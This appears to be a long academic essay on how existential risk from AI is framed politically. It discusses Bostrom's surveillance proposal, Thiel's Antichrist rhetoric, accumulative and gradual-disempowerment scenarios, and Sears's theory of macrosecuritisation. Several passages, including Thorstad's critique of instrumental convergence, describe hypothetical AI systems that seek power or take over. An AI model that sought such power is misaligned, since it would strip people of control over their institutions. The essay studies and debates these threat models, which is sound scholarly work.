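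This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that one success is enough to destroy civilisation. This might hold for a virus, but if each plotter had a bomb that could destroy one city, 800 attempts would destroy 0.8 of a city on average, which would be horrible but would not end civilisation. The second is that the plots succeed or fail independently of one another. Suppose instead that all 800 plotters use the same method, and that there is one chance in a thousand that the police's equipment cannot detect it. The chance of at least one success then falls from 55% to 0.1%, but if the equipment does fail, all 800 succeed. The average number of successes is 0.8 either way. Real plots would probably lie somewhere in between, and the plotters and the police would both learn from earlier attempts.

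If the system also wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, the police would detain 80,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every genuine plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support imprisoning people at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities.

The calculation concerns a cheap tool that thousands of people could use without help, whereas the most capable AI systems come from a few large developers with enormous data centres, which can be found without making everyone wear a camera. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a separate class of vulnerability, where a few powerful actors have incentives to take risks that fall on everyone. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Treating the developers' choices as independent is a poor assumption, because the same competition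 pushes all of them at once. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would not help much, and Bostrom thinks that stronger domestic control might even make conflict between states worse.

The 800 matter if a developer releases a model for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, because thousands of people then have their own copies. This assumes that the model can help one person do that much damage. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor its users, much as Bostrom's DNA companies would monitor their customers. For AI, then, his argument supports an authority over a few firms and their governments better than it supports one over everybody.

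### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to governments, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He expresses the opposite fear in Christian terms. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) quotes a 2022 interview in which he identified the Antichrist with "the one-world totalitarian state" and said that "we should be at least as scared of the Antichrist as of Armageddon".

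According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thiel argues that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety and create a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising way to avoid stagnation. In earlier centuries, he thinks, the Antichrist might have resembled a mad scientist. Today, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel expects a kindly administrator who talks of ethics and global coordination and cites climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify his power. Thiel calls people such as the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. He does not accuse them of meaning harm, but he thinks their treaties and moratoriums would create the institutions a tyrant needs.

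A reader can take this warning seriously without sharing the theology. In an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*, Thiel accepted the description of the prophecy as valid "or at least useful".

Thiel has developed the idea in public since September 2025, when he began a series of four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Michaelson reports in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* that tickets cost $200 and the organisers banned phones. Recordings still leaked to the press. Thiel and Sam Wolfe then published an essay, *Voyages to the End of the World*, in the November issue of the religious journal First Things. It begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* and traces the question "Will science summon or suppress the Antichrist?" through four centuries of fiction. In March 2026 Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican, and the Catholic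 universities first associated with them later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

A second essay with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, followed on 13 July. It relies on Pope Benedict XVI and on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a humanitarian and a pacifist. According to Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Benedict, while still a cardinal, opened a 1988 lecture in New York with this character, who has a doctorate in theology. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel has reportedly extended the argument to the present pope, Leo XIV, because Leo is open to regulating AI.

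### The restrainer

Thiel also draws on an obscure passage in the Bible. In the second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul writes that something, or someone, is holding back a lawless adversary until the appointed time. The Greek word for this restrainer is *katechon*. Christians have often taken the adversary to be the Antichrist and the restrainer to be the Roman Empire. The restrainer's position is ambiguous because Christ is to return to defeat the Antichrist, so holding back the Antichrist also delays Christ's return.

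Carl Schmitt, the jurist who wanted a sovereign to decide on emergencies, took up the idea during the Second World War. In each age he looked for a power that held back the end of the world, and his candidates ranged from the medieval empire to the Czech president Tomáš Masaryk, who aligned his country with the liberal West against communism. Cesarale and Pasquinelli write that Schmitt most dreaded the unification of the world through economic and technical planning. He wanted several "great spaces" instead, each led by a dominant power, and in 1942 he accused the United States of hastening world unity when it should have restrained it. This doctrine suited Germany's interests in the war. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, Thiel learned of Schmitt's ideas from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver.

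It is less clear who the restrainer is for Thiel. Cesarale and Pasquinelli, who are hostile to him, think he conflates the restrainer with the Antichrist and treats whatever holds back American capitalism as the Antichrist. Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*, reads him more simply as holding that technological advance counters tyranny, which would make inventors the restrainer. Thiel studied at Stanford under the French thinker René Girard, but *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, an essay in Genealogies of Modernity, argues that Girard spent his career exposing the violence behind social order and cannot be used to make that violence holy.

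The *katechon* is flawed as a political idea because it describes a role without giving any test of who fills it. Every government with a police force can claim to be holding back something worse. Bostrom's monitoring stations would fit the description very well, since they would keep civilisation from destroying itself, but they belong to the kind of state that Thiel fears.

### What the fear leaves out

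A treaty can restrict one technology without creating a world state. Governments used the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and treaties have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. These countries still make war, set taxes and elect or depose their own rulers. Thiel could answer that computers are involved in almost everything, so AI inspectors might see far more than inspectors of refrigerators. This is a good reason to limit what they may inspect. His fear applies much better to Bostrom's general protection against every possible black ball, which needs powers broad enough to catch inventions nobody has thought of yet.

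The second reply is about Thiel's business. Lichtenberg remarks that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and that Palantir benefits from loose oversight of surveillance. Cesarale and Pasquinelli point to Palantir's work for the American immigration authorities and the Israeli army. As with the AI executives, a business interest does not refute his argument. His inconsistency is more damaging, because Palantir sells the general kind of tool that a world state would need to find a few people among billions. He might say that he sells to separate and rival governments, which is a real difference. But in an essay he presented at Stanford in 2004, about a year after co-founding Palantir, he proposed relying less on the United Nations and more on Echelon, which he described as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services. He called it "the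 decisive path to a truly global pax Americana". This is close to Bostrom's dominant superpower, and voters would have even less say over it than over a treaty.

Thiel's argument also gives no way to weigh a real danger. If the Antichrist gains power by warning of catastrophe, a well-founded warning looks more sinister than a foolish one, because more people will believe it. Lichtenberg concludes that nobody can then discuss AI regulation in good faith. This is slightly unfair to Thiel, who acknowledges both dangers when he tells people to fear tyranny "at least as" much as Armageddon. But neither he nor Bostrom explains how to compare them.

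Suppose, for illustration, that a world authority cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but brought a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the authority would be worth having, because the combined risk would fall from 10% to 7%. If tyranny were twice as bad, its 5% would count as 10%. The weighted total would then be 12%, above the original 10%, and the world would be better off without the authority.

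Bostrom's own definitions create a problem for his argument. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, so on his older scale it could be an endurable catastrophe. But he concedes that if a pernicious ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow an alternative. On the same scale, that could be an existential catastrophe. He proposes safeguards, such as a system that works only with permission from several independent bodies, but leaves open how likely they are to hold. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. Someone who cares above all about humanity's long-term future could accept every step of his argument and still side with Thiel on world government.

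### Older plans for the world

Both men belong to a history of such plans going back about a century. Bell and Taillandier show that J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, the British scientists who hoped to remake the human species, also wanted to replace rival states with a technocratic world government. Haldane welcomed the League of Nations as a start. He expected biologists eventually to alter human emotions so that loyalty to the whole species could replace nationalism. Bernal looked to an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead, and imagined that the Earth might become a human zoo, run so cleverly that its inhabitants would not know anyone was watching.

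Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, was more cautious. He hoped to use education and the mass media to create a "single world culture" as a basis for later political unity. He did not, however, question the British Empire. From the 1970s the Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary argued that computer networks would make governments unnecessary by letting everyone take part in every decision. The libertarian extropians wanted no common institution except the market. One of them, Tom W. Bell, planned a settlement on the high seas and insisted that it "will not be a State".

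Bell and Taillandier stress that Bostrom's singleton, a single decision-maker, need not be a world state. It could enforce treaties between states, and its designers might be posthumans more competent than we are, who could make it serve every party with a say in building it. They describe Thiel as one of the billionaires who support space colonisation and human enhancement. His distrust of world government places him nearer to the extropians, although many of them wanted to abolish the state and he sells to it.

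Bell and Taillandier conclude that most of these thinkers ultimately hoped for a world without politics as we know it. The present dispute is still close to that hope. Officers in Bostrom's panopticon decide whose behaviour is suspicious, and Thiel argues that citizens who ask their governments to slow AI down are unwittingly helping a tyrant.

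## The case for existential risk as a category of analysis

One can reject Bostrom's panopticon and distrust AI executives and still think that a danger to everyone alive needs its own category. Societies handle most dangers by learning from accidents, compensating victims, and letting voters or courts restrain whoever causes the harm. Defenders of the concept of existential risk argue that none of this works if the accident could kill everybody, an argument that doesn't depend on any view about posthumans.

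### Where ordinary remedies fail

Flying became safe partly because investigators looked for the cause of each crash, and airlines and regulators then changed designs or procedures. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do this. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI could cause extinction, humanity probably has only one chance to get its response right. People may learn a good deal from smaller accidents first, but they can't safely test how a system behaves once it is powerful enough to kill everyone.

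Compensation fails too, which removes much of the law's deterrent effect. Suppose a company with £10 billion in assets is considering a project with a 1% chance of doing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 billion, but a court can't take more than the company owns, so the company's expected liability is at most £100 million, a thousandth of the expected damage. If the project kills everyone, the company pays nothing, because there is nobody left to sue and no court. The directors would die as well, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a weak one if they expect a rival to build the same thing.

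Extinction risk also raises a problem of jurisdiction, because no existing legislature or court has authority over everyone who might cause an extinction and also answers to everyone who would die in it. If a laboratory in California exposes a farmer in Bangladesh to this danger, he cannot vote in California. His government can complain to Washington, but no regulator who answers to him has power over the laboratory.

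Defenders of existential risk as a separate category argue that in an extinction every remedy would fail at once. More familiar disasters also cause deaths that no payment can reverse and harms that cross borders, but they leave some remedies available. When a reactor leaks into a neighbouring country, that country's government can still demand damages, and engineers can still build safer reactors.

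### Concern for people now alive

This argument does not depend on future generations. With eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths. A utilitarian might need no further argument. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can consider the risk from one person's point of view. If a chemical plant exposes a neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, she can object that nobody asked her, and her objection is just as strong if she is the only neighbour. Anyone alive could make the same objection to a company that builds a system it believes might kill everyone.

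This case is more modest than the longtermist one. Bostrom valued a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk at a hundred million lives. If only the living count, it is worth

8 × 10^9 × 10^−8 = 80 lives,

and a decent road-safety programme would do better. Defenders who give up the long future therefore also give up the argument from tiny probabilities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, still relied on it when they wrote that nobody needs to think an existential catastrophe likely in order to see great value in preventing it. A defender who counts only the living has to show that the danger is substantial.

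Someone who cares only about the living must also treat extinction as less special. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because of all the people who would never live. She must reach the opposite conclusion. For her, extinction is the worst in a range of enormous disasters, and a war that killed 99% of people would also destroy most courts, treaties and laboratories.

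Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, propose a definition that suits this position. They consider "existential risk" too vague and arbitrary because its best-known definitions depend on a particular vision of humanity's potential. They would return to the common-sense meaning, a risk to the existence of some particular thing, and have people specify the thing. The risk to humanity is then extinction, and the risk to global industrial society is collapse. Kemp had already criticised the field with Carla Zoe Cremer, so he came to this revision familiar with its problems.

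Beard and Kemp would also ask how much climate change, in combination with the world's other problems, adds to total existential risk. They think it is a mistake to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk. Three degrees of warming might be manageable in a world of trust and cooperation, but catastrophic in one full of autonomous weapons and hostile governments.

Beard and Kemp use climate research to show what happens when scholars neglect the worst cases. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change mention warming of 3 °C or more less often than its likelihood and impact would justify. Beard and Kemp blame the Paris Agreement's lower targets, the difficulty of modelling a much hotter world, years of attacks by the fossil-fuel industry that made scientists cautious, and a fear of spreading despair. The public still worries about catastrophe, and poor research fills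 the gap left by this neglect. This is good evidence that a field can neglect extreme outcomes for reasons unrelated to their probability. It doesn't show that scholars need the word "existential" to correct the neglect, since they could use "extreme warming" instead.

### What the critics have to answer

A threat can be both socially constructed and real. Health officials decide what counts as a case of tuberculosis, whether doctors must report it, and when to isolate a patient, but the bacterium kills people whatever they decide. Similarly, scientists and executives may have made extinction from AI a public threat by the way they talk about it, and AI may still be dangerous. This argument is correct, but it refutes few of the critics. Hobson and Corry object to the powers that might follow from a warning, and a person can accept that tuberculosis is real while objecting to the confinement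 of patients.

Defenders also point out that the origin of an idea, or the money behind it, doesn't decide whether it is true. Yet funding can distort a field in which every researcher is honest. Suppose that ten careful teams estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, with answers from 0.1% to 20%, and that a donor who fears extinction renews the grants of the three most alarmed. Ten years later a reader will find a literature in which everybody is competent and nobody gives a low figure. The pressure can run the other way as well. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down, and the fossil-fuel campaigns made climate scientists more cautious. (Risto Uuk, one of the article's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers should apply the same test to him.)

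The defenders' best reply is that if people refuse to treat extinction as a public question, they leave it to whoever is already building the systems. In the same way, when a town has no law about its river, the owner of the mill upstream decides what goes into the water. Critics who ask who gains power from warnings about extinction should also ask who gains power when the public doesn't discuss it.

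A critic can reject the language of extinction and still want to govern AI companies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute in Australia in 2021, when the government proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, but they eventually reached an agreement with the government. The companies' resistance shows how much power they had, yet the government managed to bargain with them over an ordinary media law without appealing to existential risk. Labour, competition and consumer law could restrain AI companies in many similar ways. But such laws don't settle whether a company may take a small chance of killing everyone in return for a large benefit, and the defenders of existential risk as a category are right that failing to discuss this question favours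 the companies building AI.

Finally, a critique that can't tell a warranted alarm from an unwarranted one can't tell anybody what to do. A simple sum shows what is missing. Suppose that a danger, if real, would cause a loss *L*, that some measure would prevent it at a cost *C*, and that the danger has a probability *p* of being real. The measure is worth taking if

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

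If the cost is a fiftieth of the loss, the measure is worth taking when the danger is more than 2% likely. Most of what securitisation theorists write concerns the cost, *C*. If they can show that officials would abuse their new powers, making the true cost five times higher, the threshold rises to 10%. That is useful to know, but a minister cannot apply the threshold without some idea of *p*, the probability of the danger.

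Remedies can also have their own worst cases, which a single figure for *C* does not show. Beard and Kemp discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would probably lower the average risk, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked could return quickly, on top of the damage from the war.

Some critics do work on *p*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main reasons for expecting AI systems to take over, which is that power helps with almost any goal. He grants this, but thinks people wrongly infer from it that many AI systems would seek power, and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he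 also cares about other people and the law. The second inference would require showing that AI systems will care so little about anything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, including a set of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't show this.

Part of his evidence is weak. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is a poor guide to what a much more capable system would do over weeks of unsupervised work. Still, his criticism is the kind the defenders ask for, because he names the step he doubts, and someone who disagrees knows what they would have to prove.

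### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might lead to catastrophe. In the decisive kind, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a machine seizing power, leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as fraud, surveillance and lost jobs together weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until some further event sets off an unrecoverable collapse.

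Small harms can multiply. If a hospital has mains electricity, a generator and batteries, and each has a 0.1 chance of failing in a bad storm, independently of the others, the probability that all three fail is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. If years of neglect raise each chance to 0.5, no single change has caused a disaster, but the probability of a total blackout is now 0.5^3, or one in eight, which is 125 times as high. Kasirzadeh's mechanism is worse, because in her account the failures also cause one another.

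Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made people unsure what to believe, governments watch everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because nobody trusts what they say, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Earlier, most of these problems would have seemed bad but ordinary.

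One objection is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption spreads fast, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. The same connections also brought vaccines to much of the world within two years. Her scenario makes a global collapse imaginable, but its least supported claim is that nobody could ever recover from one.

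For political theorists, the most important part of her argument is about government. She thinks decisive risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and rapid-response plans. For accumulative risks, she favors many separate bodies, each watching one sector and sharing its findings, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks. If she is right, accepting that AI is an existential risk doesn't commit anyone to a single central authority. It may even be a reason to avoid one, since an authority watching for a rogue superintelligence could miss what is happening to courts and newspapers.

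Kasirzadeh also rejects the usual division between existential and social risks, because on the accumulative view existential risks can grow out of social ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had moved in this direction by using Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, as a war between great powers might. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI. She suspects that the model leaves something out because people in AI safety tend to imagine too few ways for a threat to develop.

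### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that, unlike accumulative risk, might never include a crash. Each AI system does more or less what its owner asks, but people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because these no longer depend on them.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why large institutions serve people at all. They think explicit pressures, such as votes and boycotts, matter less than the implicit pressure that comes from institutions needing human work and human minds to function. People rarely notice this dependence because it has always existed.

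In the economy, dependence works through wages. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. People can buy coffee because somebody pays them to do useful work, and farmers and shippers supply coffee because people can buy it. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff lose to competitors that use AI. Less of the money then goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

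Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs and customs need human minds to carry them. A belief that ruins its believers therefore tends to disappear along with them. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas to one another without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their texts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly through machines.

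States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and a general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI with a "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. An automated police force would weaken revolt as the citizens' last resort.

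Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy may only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This would solve citizens' economic problem, but they would then depend on the government for their living and lose much of their leverage over it, because it would no longer depend on them for revenue.

The result might be what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure food, land or energy against competition from machines, and may die out. Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. The process could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first compete with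 teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams may win because they are faster, even if their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them.

This argument is more political than most writing on existential risk because the harm it describes is the loss of the ability to govern. Its weakest claim is that influence depends on usefulness. Norway gets part of its income from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments take great care not to anger them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else, and that no country has ever tried to do without its whole population. That is true, so neither side has a real test case.

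### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Prague philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that both gradual scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička accuses Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society adapts. Their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process, such as people organising when they lose their jobs or their freedom. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

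Jedlička expects societies to divide. People whose living depends on AI companies may become "AI-loyalists", while those who lose work or autonomy form a movement against them. Some users will grow attached to artificial companions, and others will resent a machine telling them what to do. He also expects countries to follow different paths. He thinks European labour protection and Chinese party control could each slow or redirect the technology, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

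Jedlička's argument leads to his idea of a "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for the point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control. A social singularity is an upheaval that happens because people expect that point to arrive. Expectations can have real effects even when mistaken. Earlier in the article, he gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction about AI could also defeat itself, if people who believe it stop the development that would have made it true.

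Jedlička is right that a society without strikes, elections or riots is a poor model of any real one. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and he admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts and couldn't get them elsewhere, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that leverage. Organised opposition would therefore have to win while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that an AI system might attempt a takeover whatever the public thinks.

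His account supports both sides of the wider dispute. People have a strong reason to warn publicly of a catastrophe if the warning can bring about the resistance that averts it, but they also have a reason to be careful how they warn if expecting the catastrophe can by itself start violent conflict.

### How far the word can stretch

Critics of existential framing can welcome this attention to institutions and still object to the label. Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, and propose that in the AI debate "existential risk" should mainly mean extinction. Counting gradual disempowerment as an existential risk extends the term far beyond that, to a world in which people are numerous, safe and rich.

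A world in which humanity had been permanently disempowered would be hard to recognise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they have no realistic way of getting it back. It represents influence by a number between 0 and 1, but acknowledges that choosing which forms of influence matter requires a value judgement, and that the number doesn't show how influence is distributed. The second gap is serious because if half the population has an influence of 1 and the other half has none, the average is 0.5, the same as in a society where everyone has 0.5. Many people alive today, under dictatorships or in extreme poverty, already have almost no say over the economy, culture or the state. They have little influence to lose, so critics of the word "humanity" have good reason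 to ask whose influence the theory is meant to preserve.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is sympathetic to the idea of gradual disempowerment but says the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. It also explains that waiting for one is risky because people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

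The reasons for having the category suggest a test, which is whether ordinary politics can handle the problem. Gradual disempowerment doesn't qualify as existential in its early stages, because a country can still learn from a failed experiment with automated welfare decisions, compensate the people it harmed, and pass a law through its own parliament. These remedies fail only once the loss has become permanent, and nobody knows how to identify that point in advance. Those who defend calling gradual disempowerment existential can reply that the same is true of a sudden takeover, because people can still switch the machine off until it happens. But a sudden takeover would at least be a distinct event. If a slow decline counts as existential from its first day, so might almost any change in working life or the media, and the word would no longer distinguish the problems that ordinary politics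 can't handle.

Using a concept is also different from campaigning with it. Kasirzadeh's distinction helps a regulator see that a rogue machine and a decaying information system need different institutions. A one-sentence warning of extinction leaves out the mechanism, and therefore the information about who should act. Even if the category is indispensable in research, it doesn't follow that a minister should use it on television to justify a new agency.

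Beard and Kemp partly agree. They say that research shouldn't be a public-relations exercise, but conclude that researchers in a democracy have a duty to publish honest assessments of the worst cases, with clear advice on what to do. This is hard for the critics to reject, because specialists who discussed extinction only among themselves, for fear of the public's reaction, would be deciding what everyone else may know about a danger to their own lives. A critic who fears rule by experts can't reasonably ask them to withhold the warning, but can ask them to state the mechanism, the evidence and the proposed remedy whenever they give it.

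## Security for humanity or security for the nation

Ole Wæver wanted people to use the word "security" less. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, thought that dangers to the whole species deserved the word, but that governments were wrongly protecting the nation instead of humanity. He developed this view in several papers and a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, which he had just finished when he died in a fire in March 2023. Others have since applied his theory to superintelligent AI, which governments can treat either as a danger to everyone or as a prize that a rival must not win.

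### A third kind of security

In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears compares two existing frameworks for security policy. National security protects a state, mainly from other states and mainly by armed force. Human security, which the United Nations popularised in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and persecution. According to Hobson and Corry, he judges each framework by its scale, what it protects, the threats it ranks highest and the means it uses.

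Sears found both national security and human security inadequate for dangers such as nuclear war. A government that builds more missiles to deter a rival may make its citizens safer this year, but more people will die everywhere if deterrence ever fails. An aid agency can feed the survivors but can't stop the war. Sears therefore proposed a third framework, existential security, to protect humankind from dangers that people have created and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. He thought that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

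The post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstracts of his other work, including a paper that attributes the mismatch to changes in technology. Town walls gave good protection until armies had cannon, after which townspeople needed a larger state to defend them. Sears believed that nuclear weapons and similar inventions had made the state inadequate in the same way. He may be right that the state no longer offers enough protection, but that doesn't guarantee that anything better exists.

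In another paper, Sears compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States had the capacity to destroy humanity. This makes agreement easier to imagine, since three governments would have to accept it first rather than nearly two hundred. It also means that the governments best placed to protect humanity endanger it most.

### Why great powers fail to act

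Sears's thesis is about macrosecuritisation, which here means trying to have a danger accepted as a threat to all humanity. He studied why some attempts led the great powers to act and others did not. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the subject warned of a threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, but states did too little to reduce the danger.

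He compared ten attempts, of which four succeeded at least in part: the campaigns against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. The six that failed concerned the international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI.

Sears's explanation is that two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. One treats it as a threat to humanity, so rivals should restrain themselves together, and the other treats it as a threat to the nation, so the nation has to stay ahead. Because there is no world government to settle the matter, the humanity account wins only if the great powers agree on it. It loses when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. The outcome also depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups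 influence the government, and what its leaders believe about the threat.

### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. In March the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. The report expressed doubt that inspection alone could work, because the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and an inspector can't see what a government intends. It proposed that an international authority run the uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. Any mine a government then opened on its own would be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

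President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. On 14 June he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," a line Lewis-Jones quotes in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*.

The difficulty was whether disarmament or controls would come first. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which states would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, with controls to follow. The American timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas under Gromyko's proposal the United States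 would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

Neither government behaved as if it expected success. The Americans tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, and in August Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

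Sears's three conditions fit this history well. The war had upset the balance of power, and only one of the two strongest states had the new weapon. In Washington, the scientists who wanted international control lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the bomb. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded that the weapon called for extraordinary measures, and says Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

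Still, the negotiations might have failed even if both leaders had feared the bomb more than they feared each other. Neither side could verify what the other was doing, so whoever moved first took the greater risk. Baruch's speech doesn't fit neatly into either of Sears's categories, because he appealed to all humanity to support a plan that preserved the American lead until its last step.

The post about lock-in summarises a journal article that builds on Sears, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), and that adds an explanation for why the bomb stayed. People did not agree on the danger when the weapon was new, and by the time they did, armies and alliances had come to depend on it. Nuclear deterrence is also widely thought to make major wars rarer, though far worse when they come. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be

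1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

but over an eight-year presidency it would be less than 8%. A president could therefore fear nuclear war more than he feared the Russians and still leave the problem to his successors. The same could happen with AI if each new system seemed to add only a little risk and a great deal of profit.

### Aschenbrenner's race

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known case for treating superintelligence as a matter of national security. He expects machines that can do AI research to improve one another very quickly, and the American government to take over the work in a secret programme, "the Project". His three principles are that superintelligence is a national security matter, that America must lead, and that "we must not screw it up". In his view, a lead of one or two years over China would allow the Americans to spend an extra six months on safety at the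 critical moment, but a lead of one or two months would not.

A reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay. It counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly to the danger that AI poses to humanity. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasized, but not what he ultimately cares about. He also speaks of a duty to all of humanity, and he seems to believe that an American victory would be good for everybody.

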